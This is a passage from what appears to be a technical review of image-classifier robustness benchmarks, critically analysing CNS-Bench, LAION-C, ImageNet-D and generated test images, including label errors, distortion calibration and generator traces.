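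The real distributions also differ in this way. Failures under snow build up gradually, while most failures in the cartoon style occur around 1.5. In the painting style, DeiT3's failures increase steadily, while ConvNeXt's jump at 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may label the cartoon pictures "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet category. If so, some of these failures are debatable, because a cartoon of a fox could reasonably be labeled as either a fox or a comic book.

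### Architecture, size and training data

Dünkel and colleagues rank models mainly by relative mCE, which leaves out the errors a model already makes on unshifted images, and report ordinary mCE in their supplement. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Training before the final ImageNet stage | Relative mCE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-152 | none | 79.0 | 49.8 |
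| ConvNeXt-B | none | 68.6 | 35.9 |
| DeiT3-B | none | 61.0 | 39.6 |
| VMamba | none | 57.4 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 72.2 | 46.0 |
| ViT-B | MAE, without labels | 73.2 | 38.6 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3, without labels | 66.9 | 37.9 |
| ViT-B | DINO, without labels | 63.6 | 41.2 |

VMamba is a visual state-space model, a network that reads the patches of an image in sequence and keeps a running summary. The group concludes that such models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. That holds for this one model when robustness is measured by loss in accuracy, but ConvNeXt-B makes fewer errors in total. The group also finds DeiT3 more robust than ConvNeXt, but the order reverses in their supplement, where they correct for ordinary accuracy much as effective robustness does.

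They also conclude that pre-training without labels helps more than adding labelled data. MoCo v3 and DINO support this, but MAE does slightly worse than ImageNet-21K on relative mCE. DINO's lead is uncertain because the supplement gives it 67.6 instead of 63.6, which would put it just behind MoCo v3. DeiT3-B is a bigger objection. It has the same ViT-B/16 design but is trained with labels on ImageNet alone, and it beats all three on relative mCE. The plain ViT-B is a weak baseline, and a better training recipe can apparently help as much as pre-training without labels.

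Among DeiT3 models, relative mCE improves from 74.7 for the small version to 57.4 for the large one, though not with every increase in size. The group found that higher ordinary accuracy explains this gain and that the number of parameters has no additional effect. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 has a relative mCE of only 23.0. Its web-scale training data probably included many drawings, toys and sculptures, and eight of the 14 shifts are styles like these.

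### Does a slider value mean the same thing everywhere?

Within one series, the pictures should at least get snowier as the value rises. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched the text of its shift, and the match improved in 73% of the 0.5 steps in strength. People who judged the pictures for the study found the shift clearly visible in 24% of them at strength 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. The accuracy curves are therefore probably flat up to strength 1 because most of the pictures had changed little.

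Both checks support a rising strength on average. Neither shows that strength 2 is the same amount of snow on a fox and on a mailbox, or that snow at 2 is as severe as fog at 2. ImageNet-3DCC matched its severities with a measure of image similarity, but CNS-Bench has no such calibration. A comparison with real weather doesn't settle the scale either. CNS-Bench trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it on generated and real snow, rain and fog. Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to strength 1.5, and even at strength 3 it was higher than on real photographs, where it was 70.3% for snow. CNS-Bench attributes the gap to other differences in the photographs, such as partly hidden objects, but the generated snow may also be milder than the real snow.

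Research on image-editing sliders gives more reason for caution. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) reports that equal steps often produce unequal changes, and that the CLIP-based score behind CNS-Bench's 73% often disagrees with human perception. *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes stretches where the picture barely changes, sudden jumps, and reversals where moving the slider forward partly undoes the edit. Neither paper tested the CNS-Bench sliders, but they belong to the same family.

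These problems don't affect comparisons between models at one strength of one shift, because every model is tested on the same images. The difference between ConvNeXt and DeiT3 in the painting style is therefore a real difference between the classifiers. It is less certain that classifiers fail gradually in snow but abruptly in cartoons, since the cartoon slider itself may change the images abruptly at around 1.5.

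Serrano-Lozano and colleagues propose a remedy that a benchmark could borrow. They require the perceptual distance $D$ from the original picture to grow in proportion to the slider value:

$$D(x_0, x_s) = s\,D(x_0, x_1)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original, $x_1$ the full edit and $x_s$ the picture at slider value $s$. The distance $D$ is DreamSim, a network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity. When 15 people judged which of two edits had changed a picture more, DreamSim's distances correlated with their choices at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for plain pixel differences. The slider is trained towards this rule, and its values are then respaced to even out the remaining steps. Respacing alone can't repair a slider that reverses, and it increased the reversals of one existing slider of that kind by 34%.

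For CNS-Bench, one could plot accuracy against each picture's measured distance from its unshifted original instead of against $s$. This would make the steps more even, but different shifts still wouldn't be equally hard at the same distance. A little snow over a fox's face may hide the fox while changing far fewer pixels than a cartoon filter, which may leave it obvious.

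## Can a test be built from distortions that the web does not contain?

CNS-Bench aims for realistic snow, but web-scale models have trained on many photographs of real snow. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), a different group from ImageNet-E's, gave up realism and distorted photographs in ways they expected to be rare even on the web, so that the test would still be new to models trained on web data.

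### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C is built from ImageNet validation photographs and, despite its name, contains no pictures from LAION. It uses 273 photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, fruit and tool, chosen after any that showed objects from two classes were discarded by hand. Six programs distort each photograph at five intensities, which gives 131,040 pictures.

| Distortion | What the program does | Intensity 1 | Intensity 5 |
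|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each square tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | tiles 4 pixels wide | 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | shifts random regions sideways and misaligns the colour channels | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, 200% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short, slightly bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
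| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid | by 50 brightness levels | by 150 to 255 |

Mosaics and stickers add misleading local detail, so a classifier has to use the whole picture. Glitches and vertical lines destroy texture, which many networks rely on. The shapes test whether a classifier can recognise a partly hidden object, and the checkerboard tests whether it can handle abrupt changes in lighting. The group set the intensities so that accuracy falls gradually and, at the highest intensity, either people or a ViT-B classifier can only guess.

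People choose directly among the 16 broad classes, but most of the classifiers still choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the group averages the probabilities of all the categories in each broad class. This stops a broad class from winning just because it has many categories, but it can also make such a class lose when it should win. Suppose "dog" covers 50 breeds and "ball" covers 5 kinds of ball. A classifier that gives 0.60 in total to the breeds and 0.10 to the balls has an average of 0.012 for "dog" and 0.020 for "ball", so the program records "ball". This hardly matters on clear photographs, where one strong model scores 99.8%, but it may matter when a distortion makes the classifier unsure.

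### Is ImageNet-C still new to web-scale models?

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This is good evidence that the training data now contains these corruptions, but it doesn't show how much those pictures raise a score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured that effect for styles by removing them from LAION and retraining CLIP, but *LAION-C* has no such experiment for blur or noise. Li and colleagues don't report the same search for their own distortions, although photo mosaics and glitch art are popular on the web.

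The group also argues that LAION-C is probably further from the models' training data than ImageNet-C because the same models find it much harder. The scores of strong models level off near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while on LAION-C they are lower and vary widely. But a picture can also be hard because little of it is left. The group estimates that stickers hide 66% of the object at intensity 1 and 92% at intensity 5. It also tuned the intensities until either people or models were guessing, so low scores were built into the set. By the same reasoning, the checkerboard distortion would be familiar, since a CLIP model scores 98.6% on it, but probably few web pictures look like that.

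The plateau on ImageNet-C is also partly due to having only 16 classes, because confusing two breeds of dog no longer counts as a mistake. With all 1,000 classes, models still have plenty of room to improve. In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026), OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 gets 62.5% at severity 3, about 5 points more than a baseline pre-trained on ImageNet, and does no better than the baseline on brightness or motion blur. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 50.4% for CLIP ViT-L/14 at severity 5, even with the best method it compares for adapting the model to the corrupted images. Familiar corruptions can evidently still be hard, but some are harder than others. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image representations, found that only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy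 consistently across CLIP networks.

The third piece of evidence is a Fréchet distance, which passes two sets of pictures through an encoder, summarises each set by the mean and spread of its embeddings, and measures how far apart the summaries are. The distance to LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This sounds like a direct measure of novelty, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

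- The encoder is itself a CLIP model, so the distance reflects only what CLIP picks up. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that corruptions shrink the spread of CLIP embeddings as they get more severe. A harsh distortion can therefore change the distance whether or not the web contains it.
- Part of the distance comes from the photographs underneath. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) describe ImageNet's pictures as stereotypical and overly simple, so even undistorted ones lie some way from LAION. The group gives no distance for the clean photographs, which would have shown how much the distortions add.
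- The distance compares whole sets. Ten thousand photographs of pears would also lie far from LAION as a whole, although LAION contains plenty of pears. Finding the nearest LAION picture for each test image, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for copies of photographs and sketches, would be a better check.

There is a strong argument that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar, but the argument that LAION-C's are new depends mostly on how odd they look. The argument for LAION-C seems more convincing for the checkerboard and the vertical lines than for mosaics.

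### Fifty-eight models and 19 people

The group tested 58 classifiers, and two chatbots on 48,000 of the pictures. They also tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a small bonus for blocks above 90% accuracy. The students practised on other distortions, so the ones in the test were new to them too. Together they classified 11,400 pictures.

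| Accuracy, % | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 36.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
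| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21K | 46.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

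The two EVA models are transformers that first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

The best models beat the best person by 35 points on the checkerboard, 41 on shapes and 18 on stickers. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, the gaps are between 0.5 and 4.4 points, and they go in both directions. Each person's score on a distortion is based on about 300 pictures and is uncertain by 5 or 6 points, so these three are ties. When the vertical lines were strongest, people did better than every model.

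The "best person" is also a composite. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people worked on each, and the 55.2% is the average of the six groups' best scores. Li and colleagues describe the results as a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating the best people. That fits the table, but comparing the best of 58 models with the best of about six people favours the models somewhat.

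Training on web-scale data does not guarantee a good score. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B scores 11 points lower than a ViT-B/16 trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K. The ViT-B/16 splits the image into smaller patches, which may help with fine distortions.

Li and colleagues also claim that LAION-C separates models better than older sets do. They report a standard deviation of about 27 points across nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B, compared with about 10 on other sets. However, the four LAION-2B models in their main results average between 36.4% and 57.3%, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. The 27 points probably include differences between mild and severe distortions as well as between models.

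### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

A model can match people's accuracy while failing on quite different pictures. To check this, the group computed error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce. The paper gives a range of 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. Agreement is low in both ranges, and the group concludes that the strongest models use strategies unlike people's.

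Some of this low error consistency follows from the accuracies alone. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that $\kappa$ can't be high when one side is much more accurate than the other. On the checkerboard, EVA-G gets 97.2% and the average person 53.1%. Even if people had also missed every picture that EVA-G missed, $p_o$ would be 0.559 and $p_e$ 0.529, so $\kappa$ could not exceed 0.06. Over all six distortions, where the accuracies are 67.5% and 47.0%, the ceiling is about 0.60. The observed values are below that, so a real difference in strategy remains, but it is smaller than comparing $\kappa$ with 1 suggests.

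*LAION-C* also gives no human benchmark for $\kappa$, because only one person saw each picture. Two people may not agree very often on a picture covered in stickers. For older distortions such as blur and reduced contrast, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* by Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) has several people's answers to the same pictures. People agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. Where people were reduced to guessing, their agreement collapsed, so those pictures are of little use for judging how humanlike a model is. LAION-C's strongest intensities are partly in that range.

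Xu and colleagues also point out that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people, who have no fixed training set. They grade each distortion by how far it lowers people's accuracy, measured against its normal variation on undistorted pictures. Severity 3 of one distortion can then be compared with severity 3 of another, whereas LAION-C's own intensities can't be compared this way.

### Fine-tuning shows what information is left

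To check that the distorted pictures still show enough of each object to be classified, the group fine-tuned a ViT-Huge, pretrained on LAION-2B, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs altered with the same six distortions.

| Accuracy, % | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
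| After fine-tuning | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 |

Most of the pictures can evidently be classified correctly. At intensity 5, accuracy on vertical lines rises from 19.4% to 90.0%, but accuracy on stickers reaches only 14.3%. The 1,200 stickers have a combined area about six times that of the picture, so very little of the picture can remain visible.

Li and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned model probably relies on "spurious" features that people don't use, and they don't recommend this kind of fine-tuning as a way to make models robust. The experiment only measures how much learnable information remains, and that information may not come from the object. They suspect that on heavily stickered pictures, models use scraps of background, the shortcut the turtle classifier took. A model could therefore score well on stickers because of the habit that ObjectNet and ImageNet-E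 are meant to expose.

The paper's figures for shapes and stickers are inconsistent. Its breakdown by intensity averages 12.3% for shapes and 45.4% for stickers before fine-tuning, not 64.4% and 24.6%. The figures for the other four distortions agree. In the main results, the network BEiT v2 scores 11.8% on shapes and 43.8% on stickers, much like the breakdown. The paper may have mixed results from two versions of these distortions, in which case not all the models in those two columns are comparable. This also makes it hard to judge the paper's suggestion that learning to fill in hidden patches explains the strong scores on covered objects. EVA fits the idea, but BEiT v2 learned in a similar way and scores close to chance on shapes.

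### Does it matter that nobody meets these pictures?

One objection to LAION-C is that no camera produces a photograph redrawn as vertical lines, so a classifier's failure on one may not matter to its users. Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are highly artificial, but reply that deployed models do meet unexpected inputs, and that a test of such inputs has to contain something the model has not trained on. They offer LAION-C as a proxy for challenges that nobody has foreseen.

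The reply assumes that a model robust to one kind of unfamiliar distortion will be robust to another. The LAION-C results partly support this. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C's ordinary distortions and LAION-C's artificial ones have a Kendall's tau of 0.66, so the two sets put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. But the CLIP ViT-L/14 in the table is the best model on the checkerboard distortion and 31 points behind EVA-G on stickers, so a model's average over the six distortions is a weak guide to how it would do on a new one.

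### When the test enters training data

The distorted pictures and the code are public, and the group asks others not to train on them except for analysis. That request is hard to enforce. A developer could also spoil the test without using the published pictures, by adding mosaics or random patches to the training images for other reasons. A search for near-duplicates would find copies of the test pictures but not other photographs with the same distortion.

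The fine-tuning experiment shows how large the effect of exposure could be. Mosaic accuracy rose by 35 points, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The clean accuracy would not reveal the exposure, so an outsider could easily mistake the mosaic gain for a large improvement in robustness.

Newer models have few published scores on LAION-C, and the two chatbots in the table date from 2024. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) use LAION-C's distortions to test methods that adjust a network while it is classifying distorted pictures, whereas Li and colleagues tested networks without any adjustment. Yang, Chen and Huang chose intensity 3 because the distortions are so difficult.

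LAION-C is easier to replace than a collection of rare photographs, because a new distortion takes only a short program. LAION-C also invites other researchers to contribute their own distortions. The safest version of the test would use distortions that their inventors keep private until the models have finished training.

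## Do generated images test the classifier or the generator?

LAION-C distorts photographs that people had already labelled, whereas a generated picture gets its label from the prompt, even if the generator draws something else. A classifier may misclassify such a picture because the object is missing or malformed, because an edit altered the object along with its surroundings, or because the picture contains textures that no camera would record. A score can also be too high, because Stable Diffusion and many classifiers learned from the same web pictures and may associate similar features with teapots.

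### Pictures that do not show their label

Let $w$ be the share of pictures that don't show the object in their label, and $a$ the classifier's accuracy on the rest. Let $b$ be how often the classifier gives the prompted label although the object is missing. The measured accuracy is

$$m = (1-w)\,a + w\,b$$

The value of $b$ need not be close to zero. In this invented example, model X relies on the object and model Y mostly on the background. If the prompt "a snorkel in the sea" produces only sea, model Y may still answer "snorkel" and be marked correct.

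| Measured accuracy, % (invented) | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X ($a$ = 80%, $b$ = 5%) | 80 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 65 |
| Model Y ($a$ = 78%, $b$ = 40%) | 78 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 70.4 |

Wrong labels lower both scores, but X's more. With 10% wrong labels, Y overtakes X because Y relies on the background, which a test of unusual backgrounds should penalise.

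Stronger shifts tend to produce more wrong labels, which can look like a loss of classifier robustness. Dünkel and colleagues found that, before filtering, 98% of their labelled pictures still clearly showed their class at slider strength 1, but only 71% did at 2.5. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the clear pictures right at both strengths and misses all the others. Its score falls from 88% to 64%, although the snow and cartoon styles had no effect on it. The filter in their benchmark, CNS-Bench, removes most of this error.

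ImageNet-D's filter, which keeps only the pictures that four models misclassify, has the opposite effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures that effect by applying the same rule to ImageNet's validation photographs, which people have since relabelled. The rule keeps 10.8% of the photographs. Of these, 41.4% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the full set. The share of wrong labels after filtering is

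$$\theta = \frac{\pi\,c}{f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share before filtering, $c$ is the share of wrongly labelled pictures that survive, and $f$ is the share of all pictures that survive. The measured figures imply that about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs survive, but only 7% of the correctly labelled ones.

Filtering a generated pool could also raise its share of wrong labels. If 2% of the pictures lacked their object, 40% of those passed the filter, and the filter kept 5% of the pool, then 16% of the remaining pictures would have wrong labels. The 2% is only a guess, and people still have to check the remaining pictures. ImageNet-D had such a check, with 91% agreement. If the other 9% of its labels are wrong and CLIP ViT-B/16 misses all of those pictures, the model's accuracy is 24% on the rest, compared with 21.9% on the full set. Wrong labels therefore explain little of the low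 scores on the released set, unless the check missed many of them.

The replay also helps interpret ImageNet-D's control, for which Zhang and colleagues chose real ImageNet photographs by the same rule. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores only 11.1% on those photographs. If 41.4% of them are mislabelled and CLIP misses all of those, it scores about 19% on the correctly labelled ones, much closer to its 24% on the generated pictures. Most of the apparent difference in difficulty may therefore come from ImageNet's labels. The replay matches the control only approximately, because it covers all 1,000 categories and the control covers 113.

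### Edits that change more than the request

When an image editor damages the object it should preserve, accuracy falls and the drop is wrongly attributed to the requested change. Malik and colleagues showed, by hiding the backgrounds, that such damage could account for the whole drop in accuracy on LANCE's images.

Side effects of editing can also raise a classifier's accuracy. An editor may add things that usually accompany the object, which may be why some of ObjectCompose's backgrounds raised CLIP's accuracy. An edited set can then underestimate how much an unusual background would lower accuracy.

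### Traces that the generator leaves

Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of a picture, and a decoder then expands it into pixels. Both steps can leave regularities that photographs lack, such as very smooth surfaces or faint repeating patterns. The Fourier transform, which ImageNet-E uses to measure busy backgrounds, shows a repeating pattern as an unusually strong wave. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) cite earlier findings that GANs, an older family of generators, left detectable traces in the shortest waves, and they expect newer families to leave their own.

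Networks can learn to spot these traces. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) trained a classifier to separate real ImageNet animals from pictures of the same classes made by Stable Diffusion 2 and 3. It was over 98% accurate on whole pictures and over 90% accurate on small patches, so some of the difference is in local texture rather than composition.

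Other traces survive heavy processing. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 with a four-way task, apparently to name the generator that made a picture. It reached 100% accuracy, even after strong colour changes. Shuffling large patches of the pictures made almost no difference, and neither did passing the pictures through an autoencoder, which compresses and then decodes them. The autoencoder should have made the task much harder if the fine patterns left by a generator's decoder had been the only clue.

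These results show that the traces exist, but an object classifier might ignore them. Measuring their effect on accuracy requires comparing generated and real pictures of the same classes. Khan and colleagues did this with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of real photographs 32 pixels wide. They generated 60,000 pictures of these classes with three generators from late 2025 (FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512) and shrank them to the same size. They tested 17 classifiers trained on the real photographs, then fine-tuned each on the generated pictures and tested it on real photographs again.

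| Accuracy, % | Real photographs | Generated pictures | Real photographs, after fine-tuning on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.8 | 96.9 | 94.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 98.5 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 78.3 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1 | 85.0 | 73.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7 | 84.7 | 52.0 |

All 17 classifiers do worse on the generated pictures, by 1.8 to 9.1 points. The seven networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 lose 7.4 points or more, while seven of the eight that were first trained on ImageNet lose at most 4.3. All the classifiers were tested on the same pictures, so a classifier's earlier training strongly affects how much worse it does on them. The ranking hardly changes, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 between the two sets.

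The loss cannot all be attributed to traces, because a fifth of the prompts asked for difficult views, such as a partly hidden object. Shrinking the pictures from 512 to 32 pixels also removed the finest detail, so any traces there cannot have contributed. Traces could have a larger effect on full-size pictures.

The last column shows that a network can adapt to generated pictures at the expense of real ones. After fine-tuning, ResNet-50 classifies 98.7% of the generated pictures correctly but only 52% of the real photographs. ViT-Base/16 loses no accuracy on the real photographs, so the loss isn't inevitable. The ResNet-50 result supports the suspicion that much of the improvement on ImageNet-D after fine-tuning on generated pictures came from learning the generator's style. It doesn't test that experiment directly, because the experiment kept the real ImageNet photographs in the training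 mix.

Generated pictures can also be easier to classify than photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a separate ResNet-50 on pictures from each of 13 generators, then tested each network on real photographs and on new pictures from its own generator. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 73.0% on the real photographs.

| Training pictures from | Accuracy on real photographs, % | Accuracy on pictures from the same generator, % |
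|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The paper's explanation is that the generated classes are easier to separate, which suggests that a generator produces fairly uniform pictures of each class. A test set from such a generator would contain few unusual examples, which would raise scores. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which made ImageNet-D, is the main exception, with only 51.6% on its own pictures. The difficulty of a generated test therefore depends a great deal on the generator.

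Traces left by the generator thus lower scores, while typical pictures raise them. This may be why classifiers lost accuracy on the CIFAR-style pictures, while CLIP ViT-L/14 scored about 20 points higher on ImageNet-D's unfiltered pictures than on ImageNet. An average score can't separate the two effects.

### Shared training data and CLIP's text network

Stable Diffusion and many open CLIP models were trained on LAION data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 as trained on the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B. CLIP was also used to filter LAION, by discarding pairs whose picture and caption matched poorly, and *LAION-5B* (2022) discusses the risk that this filter strengthens CLIP's biases.

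The text encoder is another link. According to *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024), Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the one from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Version 2.0 replaced it with the text encoder from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B.

Suppose the generator and the CLIP classifier both learned from the web that a "mailbox" is a red box on a post. The generator would then draw that kind of mailbox and CLIP would recognize it, although many real mailboxes look different. This would raise CLIP's score relative to classifiers trained only on ImageNet. CNS-Bench uses Stable Diffusion 2.0 and ImageNet-D uses 2.1, whereas the CLIP classifiers in both papers appear to be OpenAI's. Any shared bias in these papers would therefore come from similar training data, not an identical text network.

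CLIP's similarity scores are one piece of evidence for a connection. *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that, across several generators, pooled CLIP text embeddings are more similar to generated pictures than to real ones. Some of the difference remained even when the text didn't match the picture.

A higher similarity to the correct name doesn't necessarily help CLIP classify an image, because a zero-shot classifier picks the category with the highest similarity. If a photograph of a teapot has a similarity of 0.25 to "teapot" and 0.24 to "kettle", and a generated image has 0.28 and 0.27, CLIP gives the same answer for both. Accuracy rises only if similarity to the correct name increases more than similarity to the other names, which the experiment didn't measure.

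The accuracies published in CNS-Bench allow a rough test of whether Stable Diffusion's images suit CLIP in particular. If they do, CLIP's errors should fall more than other models' errors when unshifted generated images replace ImageNet photographs. The last column is calculated from the figures of Dünkel and colleagues.

| Model | Error on ImageNet, % | Error on unshifted generated pictures, % | Share of the error that remains, % |
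|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 37.4 | 13 | 35 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 32.3 | 13 | 40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.0 | 13 | 52 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.5 | 10 | 35 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 9 | 45 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.2 | 7 | 43 |

CLIP ViT-B/16 gains 19 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 gains 11, but CLIP started with more errors. Across the six CLIP models in the paper, 33 to 52% of the error remains, compared with 35 to 60% for the nine ResNets and ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet. These ranges are consistent with a small CLIP advantage but don't suggest a large one, even though the benchmark's filter uses CLIP. The comparison is crude because the generated images cover only 100 categories.

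Dependence shows up more clearly when the generator itself does the classifying. A diffusion classifier adds noise $\varepsilon$ to a picture and asks the generator to predict that noise once for each candidate text $c$. It chooses the text that gives the smallest average error:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left\| \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2$$

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) tests classifiers built from diffusion models on pictures that diffusion models generated, with questions about colour, position and counting. Accuracy is high on pictures from the model the classifier is built from and lower on pictures from a different one. A score on pictures from the same model therefore overstates how well the classifier does on other pictures.

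A classifier doesn't gain this advantage merely by using the same kind of network. Dünkel and colleagues also tested a diffusion classifier based on a different generator, which shares Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but has a noise-predicting network trained separately on ImageNet. On a subset of the snow and cartoon pictures, this classifier lost 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT and 5 for MAE, a ViT first trained to fill in hidden patches. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data remain in their benchmark, so they can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift.

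### What each remedy can rule out

| Remedy | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People check the pictures | missing or badly malformed objects | changes and traces that people don't notice |
| The generator processes a photograph with no change requested | damage from the processing itself | damage from drawing new content, and traces of full generation |
| Several generators | results caused by the habits of one generator | traces, training data and prompts common to all of them |
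| Matched real photographs | a large overall gap between generated and real pictures | which of the possible causes produced a gap |
| Newer generators | some malformed objects, and dependence on CLIP's text network | uniform pictures, and web data shared with classifiers |

Human checks are only as reliable as the question asked. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators judged whether a given label was present in a photograph. For nearly 40% of the ImageNet photographs, they accepted another label at least as often as the original. For ImageNet-D, ten workers answered the same kind of leading question about each picture, and were told that the object might have rare materials or styles. Asking people to choose among several similar names would be a stricter test.

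Careful selection by hand can still remove many of the wrong labels that a failure filter concentrates in a test set. For *Hard or Mislabeled?*, one annotator labelled 200 ImageNet-A pictures without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 pictures with a clear answer, 10% had a wrong label, about the same share as in ImageNet itself. The share was higher in ImageNet-Hard, which contains pictures that CLIP misclassified in all of 324 crops. Among its pictures from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label, even after its builders removed 2,280 doubtful pictures from the set.

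Replacing the human checkers with chatbots is cheaper but unreliable. The same paper describes a check that counted a label as wrong only when two chatbots, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed that it was. The check caught 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet photographs selected by strict filters, but only one of the 14 that the annotator found in ImageNet-A. Using chatbots to check generated pictures would require a separate comparison with human labels.

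ImageNet-E and LANCE pass real photographs through the generator unedited, so that both sets of images being compared carry the same decoder marks. This control is weaker for images generated from text alone, because the four-way classifier described above could still tell its classes apart after all the images had passed through an autoencoder. Differences in style or content probably remained, and passing a photograph through the generator would not reproduce them.

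Using several generators shows whether a result depends on one of them. Khan and colleagues trained networks to separate real from generated pictures. The networks were 97 to 99.9% accurate on pictures from the three generators used in training, and 79 to 96% accurate on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which they had not seen. So some of the traces that generators leave in pictures are specific to one generator, but a good detector finds many that the new generator shares. The shared traces may come partly from the procedure, since all four generators received the same style of prompt and all the pictures were shrunk in the same way. Averaging over generators can't remove traces that come from the procedure.

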